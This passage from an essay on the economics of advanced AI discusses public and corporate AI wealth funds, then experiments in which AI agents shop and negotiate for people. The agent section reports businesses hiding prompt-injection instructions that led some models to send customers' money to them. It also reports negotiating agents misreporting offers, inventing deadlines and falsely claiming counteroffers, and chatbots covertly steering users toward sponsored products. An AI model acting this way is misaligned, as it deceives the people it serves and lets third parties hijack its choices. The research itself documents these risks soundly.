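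On this ranking, Anthropic's pledge is philanthropy, Sanders and OpenAI propose sovereign wealth funds, and Trump Accounts are a small form of basic capital. The order isn't strict, because a democratic fund that voted its shares aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than they would have as millions of separate shareholders. Basic capital also gives people little say if their shares carry no votes. Investors in the Czech investment funds, which were nominally basic capital, controlled almost nothing.

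A simple argument for giving people cash is that it lets them decide how much control to buy, whereas a scheme that locks money into capital decides for them. Food is important too, but governments don't usually choose it for people. A recipient could spend a basic income on voting shares, bonds or a family farm, or she could spend it all and trust that the next payment will arrive.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide capital anyway. First, people could save too little or invest badly, especially if they are used to living on wages and assume the state will always look after them. Second, a household that keeps its shares also protects its neighbours, because if a few people own nearly all the robots, they may be able to dominate everyone else. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect everyone from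 an oppressive state. Third, a large fund can buy into private companies that would never deal with someone who has $500, and it can coordinate the votes of many small owners.

The argument about neighbours seems the strongest of these. Cash could largely fix bad investing if it came with cheap index funds, and pooled funds can exist without the state. But no individual has much reason to keep her shares just because her small holding helps protect others. If she sells to the richest investor, she gets the full price, while everybody shares the loss of power. But most small shareholders never vote, so spreading shares widely may not spread much power unless the owners have an easy way to act together.

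Big investors have sources of control besides votes. Google, NVIDIA, AMD and four other companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares when it listed. These shares have no vote on general matters, but several of the buyers also supply Anthropic with chips or computing. Zinner reports that their contracts cover, among other things, when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A public fund could also ask for contractual rights, such as the right to inspect safety records, and some of these might be worth more than a few per cent of the vote.

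### When the state owns what it regulates

A government that owned half of the AI industry would lose money whenever it made the industry less profitable. If a safety rule cut the value of $14 trillion of AI companies by 10 per cent, the public fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $103. Voters would notice the smaller payment immediately but might never notice a disaster that the rule had prevented. A public stake could therefore lead people to lobby against regulation that protects them.

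The US government already faces a conflict of this kind. In August 2025, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips in China in return for export licences. The officials who decide whether such exports endanger national security now work for a government that earns more if it approves them.

A government's interests as an owner could also distort competition. If it held stakes in today's largest companies, it might review mergers less strictly or hinder a foreign rival. As with the taxes Nayebi studied, a monopoly's larger profits would bring in more public money.

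Defenders of public ownership can answer that taxes create much the same conflict. A state that takes half of AI companies' profits in tax loses half of any profit its rules cost them. Norway owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor and still regulates it strictly, with one body managing the shares and another inspecting the platforms. A fund could also hold non-voting shares, or it could own a small part of every company in the country, in which case it would gain little from helping one industry at the expense of others.

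Sanders wants the shares partly for their votes. His commissioners would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition and environmental sustainability while keeping the fund financially sound. These goals will sometimes conflict, and the bill's summary doesn't rank them. Commissioners would also need protection from dismissal by the president. In 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissal in court. If a president could remove commissioners who controlled large blocks of votes in every big AI company, the fund would concentrate power in the presidency, contrary to the bill's purpose.

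Separating the regulator from the fund would reduce this danger but not remove it, because the same Congress would write the safety laws and spend the dividend. The conflict is worse when the payment is most people's main income. Americans might accept a smaller dividend for safer AI if the dividend were $1,030 a year, but many could not afford to if it were $15,000 and they had no wages.

### Risky shares and companies that leave

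AI shares are volatile. Anthropic's shares reached $114.99 on their first day and closed the next at $88.91, a fall of 23 per cent. The company has about $900 billion in commitments over many years, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, while its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. Losses would shrink the payments people receive, even though the government wouldn't have to cover them and Sanders's office says that companies would bear them. If AI shares fell by 78 per cent, as the technology-heavy Nasdaq index did between 2000 and 2002, a payment of $1,030 would drop to about $230.

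For workers, though, this risk partly offsets the risk of losing their jobs to AI. If AI disappoints, AI shares will fall, but most people will keep their jobs. If AI replaces workers, the shares will probably be worth a great deal. A stake in AI companies could therefore insure people against losing their wages better than a diversified fund.

A public share in AI companies would fail as insurance if AI displaced workers without making its owners rich. Competition could push the price of AI services down to their cost, or the profits could go to companies in other countries. Growiec and colleagues expect software to lose its value under full automation while hardware earns nearly everything. A stake in a single model developer would then be poor protection. Sanders's bill would do better because it also covers data centres, computing infrastructure and robots, and OpenAI's diversified fund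 might do better still.

Critics of Sanders's bill also warn that it would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad, according to The Center Square. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters overseas if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. But it could do little about a company that started abroad and stayed there. It would also discourage some new companies at home. Investors who expect a start-up to be worth $1 billion on average would be willing to spend $700 million to build it, but not if they expected to lose half of it to the fund, which would leave them with $500 million.

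A government could avoid most of this by taxing only existing companies, whose owners can't undo the investments they have made, but the fund would then own nothing in companies founded later. Buying shares at the market price would be easier on owners than taking them, but the government would have to raise the $7 trillion some other way.

### Depending on a company's goodwill

Company funds raise the opposite worry, that the public would have too little power over the owners. Anthropic can choose who receives money from its fund and how much to tell them about the rest of its giving. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused it of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Nonprofits and unemployed workers who received grants might hesitate to criticise the company because they would depend on its goodwill.

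Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and has said it will publish a public benefit report and more about the fund's governance. These steps would help people see where the money went but would not give anyone a right to it. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but told the Associated Press that he wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening. An irrevocable transfer to trustees whom the company couldn't appoint or dismiss would be a much stronger commitment, but Anthropic would lose the flexibility it wants.

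### People outside the United States

All the national plans leave out most of the people AI may put out of work. OpenAI's proposal covers citizens, and Trump Accounts pay the $1,000 only to children who are American citizens. Sanders's office promises money to "everyone in America", which may include immigrants but still excludes a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American model. If AI's value comes from humanity's collective knowledge, she has as good a claim on it as someone in America.

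Dividing Sanders's $7 trillion among all 8.3 billion people would give each a share of about $840, yielding $42 a year. American voters would probably not accept $42 instead of $1,030. Other governments could tax the use of American AI within their own borders, but a country that depended on those systems would struggle to resist objections from the companies or the US government. Foreign governments could also buy AI shares, as Norway's fund does, though the countries that most need the income have the least money to invest.

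Private funds can spend their money abroad. If Anthropic's fund held $75 billion and paid out 5 per cent a year, it would distribute $3.75 billion annually. Divided among all Americans, that is the $11 each a year mentioned above. At the Kenyan experiment's rate of $0.75 a day, it would provide a basic income to more than 13 million people, who would have no vote on whether the payments continued.

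## When AI agents choose and bargain for people: market experiments

Someone with $15,000 a year from shares, taxes or a public fund would still have to decide which lease to sign, which insurance to buy and how to use any money left over. The claims processor from Ohio can judge a job offer but perhaps not a mortgage contract. If AI systems understood prices, contracts and investments much better than she did, she would have good reason to let one choose and bargain for her. Her income could then be secure while somebody else directed how she used it. Researchers have begun to test how well such agents serve people, mostly in simulated markets, though one experiment involved real goods such as a snowboard and a broken bicycle.

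### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let the company's AI model, Claude, trade their belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the office messaging system, without checking with the employees before closing a deal. They made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, including one that got a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees met to hand over the goods.

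Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

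The average price was about $20, so a buyer with the weaker agent lost roughly 12 per cent of the price. Someone who spent $15,000 a year at that disadvantage would lose about $1,800. The real loss would probably be smaller, because most shops don't haggle.

The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they saw both sets of results, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. The group was small, and a few dollars on second-hand goods are easy to overlook. But an ordinary customer would be even less likely to notice, because she wouldn't see the deals a better agent could have got her.

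Tougher instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no measurable effect once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. The market was also friendly, since everyone was a colleague and nobody was trying to cheat.

### Simulated shops and restaurants

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, included cheats. Their team, mostly at Microsoft, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own AI agent. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her gain from an order is

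gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets all her requirements and 0 if it doesn't, and value is twice the usual price of the items. If the food usually costs $20, a correct order at $18 leaves her $22 better off, and a wrong one leaves her $18 worse off.

When the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, more search results led to worse choices. Increasing the number from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third, so a restaurant would gain more from replying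 quickly than from cooking better food or charging less.

Some businesses invented awards and reviews, or used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but GPT-4o and some smaller models often sent all their customers' money to the businesses that used them.

Honest sellers and platforms can influence agents too. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had three models shop in a mock online store that showed eight products at a time, and varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges at random. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability of picking product j is

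P(j) = e^(U_j) ÷ (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_8))

where U_j is a score that adds up everything that makes product j attractive to the agent. With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the store adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of selection by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product that had a 10 per cent chance of selection now has a 24 per cent chance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same badge raises the chance to 43 per cent.

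A product's position on the page mattered as much. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to pick a product near the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top, so a customer who had learned her agent's bias would have had to relearn it.

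Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of influence in money. They offered agents two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen it, and raised its price until agents picked it only half the time. With six of these sentences, agents chose the product at least 95 per cent of the time when prices were equal, yet the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. In the most extreme case, an agent was as likely to buy headphones for $121 with the sentence as for $100 without it. Paying a little extra isn't necessarily a mistake when a claim about popularity is true, because the claim is useful information, but a seller can add one for free whether or not it is true.

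### Newer models

Most of these models are now out of date. Buecheler and colleagues ran their full set of tests only on GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in 11,200 negotiations over things like a used car or an engineer's contract. Another AI model played the person the agent represented.

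Agents got results 13.7 per cent better when this simulated person took part than when they worked from written instructions alone. Advice at the start produced about half the gain, and a simulated person who only sent messages like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing. This suggests people do better if they stay involved, though a language model is probably a more attentive client than most people. With Claude Sonnet 5 the gain was only 1.7 per cent, which could be chance, so the benefit of staying involved may not last.

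In 14.3 per cent of the games with a person present, agents misled or wrongly pressured the person they worked for. One reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Others invented deadlines or claimed to have sent counteroffers when they had not. This behaviour was unrelated to the quality of the final deal, so a client could not detect it from her results.

### Agents with another master

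Those agents had no reason to favour the other side, but a company that provides a free shopping agent may earn more when customers choose certain products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they could keep or exchange for $1. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. On an ordinary search page that moved these books towards the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2 per cent did. The five models tested (including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) had similar effects.

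A warning and clear "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book only to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing, 40.7 per cent still chose a sponsored book, and only about one person in seven reported noticing any bias.

The stakes were low, since about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. People might resist more when choosing a pension. But participants the chatbot persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping them fell by only about 5 percentage points. The chatbot may have changed what they wanted. If so, asking whether they were satisfied would not reveal a problem.

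An AI agent's provider has some power even if the agent is honest. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform whose AI ranks products by what each customer really values. The platform still decides whether the AI shows the customer several products to compare or picks one for her to accept or refuse.

Sellers can also use agents that know more than the buyer. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 acted as self-interested experts, like a mechanic serving customers who know less about cars. The market as a whole did better over repeated rounds, but without a reputation system, consumers were about as well off as if they had stayed out of the market.

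### The cost of checking an agent's work

A client who reads her agent's negotiations might not be able to tell that it bargained badly. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents reached agreement 96.2 per cent of the time, and their conversations looked competent. Yet the average deal wasted 20.5 per cent of the value the two sides could have shared. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing, but 76.6 per cent of the deals did not include it.

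Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become the scarce input in an economy full of AI agents. The cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. Buying printer paper is cheap to automate and cheap to check. Choosing a pension may also be cheap to automate, but the client might not discover a mistake for 30 years. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks like this, which machines can do cheaply but people can't afford to check.

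Each person can reasonably skip the check. Suppose an independent adviser charges $300 to review an agent's choice of insurance, and the agent makes a mistake costing $1,000 one time in ten. The review would save the client $100 on average, so she is $200 better off without it. If everyone reasons this way, mistakes and hidden commissions can spread. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy" in which measured output grows while people get less of what they wanted.

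They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, which machines are taking over, and experts who write down what they know help train their replacements. Using one AI system to check another is cheaper, but both may miss the same errors.

Human checking would stay scarce only while people could catch errors that machines missed, and under full automation they might not. People can also share the cost of checking. If a regulator reviewed 1,000 of an agent's choices at $300 each, the review would cost $300,000, or 3 cents per user for an agent with 10 million users. It would reveal a general bias towards sponsored insurers, but not that a particular customer's policy excluded her illness.

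### The welfare theorem when an agent does the choosing

The first welfare theorem is a standard proof in economics that markets serve people. It holds that if competition is perfect and everything people care about has a price, the market outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement of goods could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

To prove this, suppose some rearrangement would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana's new basket of goods must cost more than her present one, or she would have bought it already. For much the same reason, everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one. Together, the new baskets therefore cost more than the old ones. But firms are already producing the most valuable output they can at these prices, so the economy cannot supply the new baskets.

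If an agent shops for Ana, we can no longer conclude that she would already have bought the better basket if she could afford it, because her agent might have passed it over. The proof also takes Ana's preferences as given. If a company's AI can change what she wants, her purchases are weaker evidence that the market served her.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the theorem for an economy in which people value their freedom to choose as well as the goods they get. Markets are still efficient in this wider sense under some extra conditions. Each agent must choose what its owner would have wanted, either because it shares the owner's goals or because fees and penalties induce it to. Anyone who manipulates another person's beliefs or desires must pay for the effect or be subject to rules that control it. Buyers must be able to verify what they are getting and who is liable for it.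 It must also be settled in advance whose welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does. If every AI system is only a tool, the result reduces to the original theorem.

Perrier also limits how much a disloyal agent can cost its owner. Let W be what an option is worth to her, U the score her agent gives it, and D = U − W the difference. Then

her loss ≤ D(option chosen) − D(best option)

Suppose two phone plans have the same price. Plan A is worth $100 to Ana and plan B is worth $80, but the agent's provider earns a $30 commission on B. If the agent adds the commission to B's value, it scores A at 100 and B at 110 and chooses B, so Ana loses $20. Her loss from this kind of choice can't exceed the commission, so a cap on commissions would also cap the harm. With a $5 commission, the agent would score B at 85 and choose A.

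When one of Perrier's conditions fails, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, but the market may still work well. Real markets have never met even the original conditions, and advertisers were shaping people's desires long before AI. Perrier responds that AI makes delegation and manipulation so easy that economists can't treat them as minor exceptions. A more serious limitation for anyone without wages is that efficiency doesn't measure who gets what. An economy could meet every condition while one family owned every machine and Ana starved.

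### Loyalty, access, switching and limits

Perrier suggests dealing with disloyal agents through liability, audits and disclosure of how their makers trained them. The law could go further and impose a duty of loyalty like the one that forbids lawyers from secretly taking money from the other side. The e-book experiment suggests that a ban on commissions would protect people better than labels would. But customers who don't notice that an agent has steered them won't sue, so an outside body would need access to the agent's records. That body would have to be more independent than the courts that oversaw the Osage's guardians.

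A loyal agent can also bargain badly. Nothing suggests that Haiku was disloyal to the employees it represented, but it got them worse prices. Giving everyone the same model would have removed that gap, but it would do less for a tenant facing a large landlord. A company with 10,000 apartments can spend $100,000 to improve its agent's bargaining at $10 per lease, while a tenant would have to spend the same $100,000 on a single lease. Small savers have the same trouble paying for investment advice. A tenants' association or a public service could spread the cost as the landlord does, so equal access probably requires people to bargain together as well as to have good models.

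A right to switch agents would put pressure on bad providers if customers could take their records with them and knew which agents were better. Project Deal suggests they often wouldn't know. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards showing how each model responds to things like position, price and endorsements. Reducing agents' biases would help even people who never switched. In a simulation in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), reducing the AI's biases by 75 per cent cut a measure of consumer harm from 37.1 to 10.9 per cent.

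The law could also forbid agents to sell a home, take out a large loan or give up a public payment without their owner's approval. That approval offers little protection if the owner knows only what the agent says about the deal. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, the simulated person had to consent to the final deal without seeing the negotiation, and some agents used false urgency to get that consent. A waiting period and a summary from a second, independent agent would make approval more meaningful. The drawback of such limits is that people who find contracts baffling may want the most help with their largest decisions.

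### Good advice for people who could never afford it

Rich people have long paid others to choose and bargain for them. A billionaire who leaves her taxes to accountants and her contracts to lawyers doesn't seem less free than a clerk who struggles through the forms alone. The claims processor can't afford a lawyer to read her mortgage or an accountant to challenge a hospital bill. A loyal AI agent could do both, and could tell her about lenders and landlords she would never have found. On this view, AI agents would widen choices much more for ordinary people than for the rich, who already have good advice.

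A simulated car-rental market gives this view some support. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, gave AI assistants to half of 200 simulated renters. The rental contracts included an extra that renters paid for unless they cancelled it online before a deadline. Renters without help usually read the terms, but they cancelled in time on only 36 per cent of rentals. When assistants could cancel for renters, the figure was 97 per cent. The assistants saved renters $13.70 a day at first, but the saving fell to $8.70 after sellers changed their prices.

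Renters who had no assistant paid about $0.40 a day more, but this could be chance, so it doesn't clearly show that sellers recovered their losses from them. In a simpler version, where sellers followed fixed pricing rules, these renters paid $3.60 more, so the result depends a good deal on how sellers behave. The renters were language models, and they read the small print hundreds of times as often as real people do.

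When sellers accepted cancellations only by phone, the success rate with an assistant fell to 13 per cent. An agent that can make phone calls might get around this, but companies could create other obstacles, so a loyal agent may also need a legal right to act for its owner.

Cordelli's objection, that people could not regard a life planned by a machine as their own work, would remain even if agents were loyal and companies had to deal with them. The comparison with lawyers answers part of this objection, because a client decides what she wants and can get a second opinion, overrule the advice or replace her lawyer. But if banks, landlords and benefit offices dealt only with AI agents, the claims processor would have to have an agent, even though she could still choose a different one.
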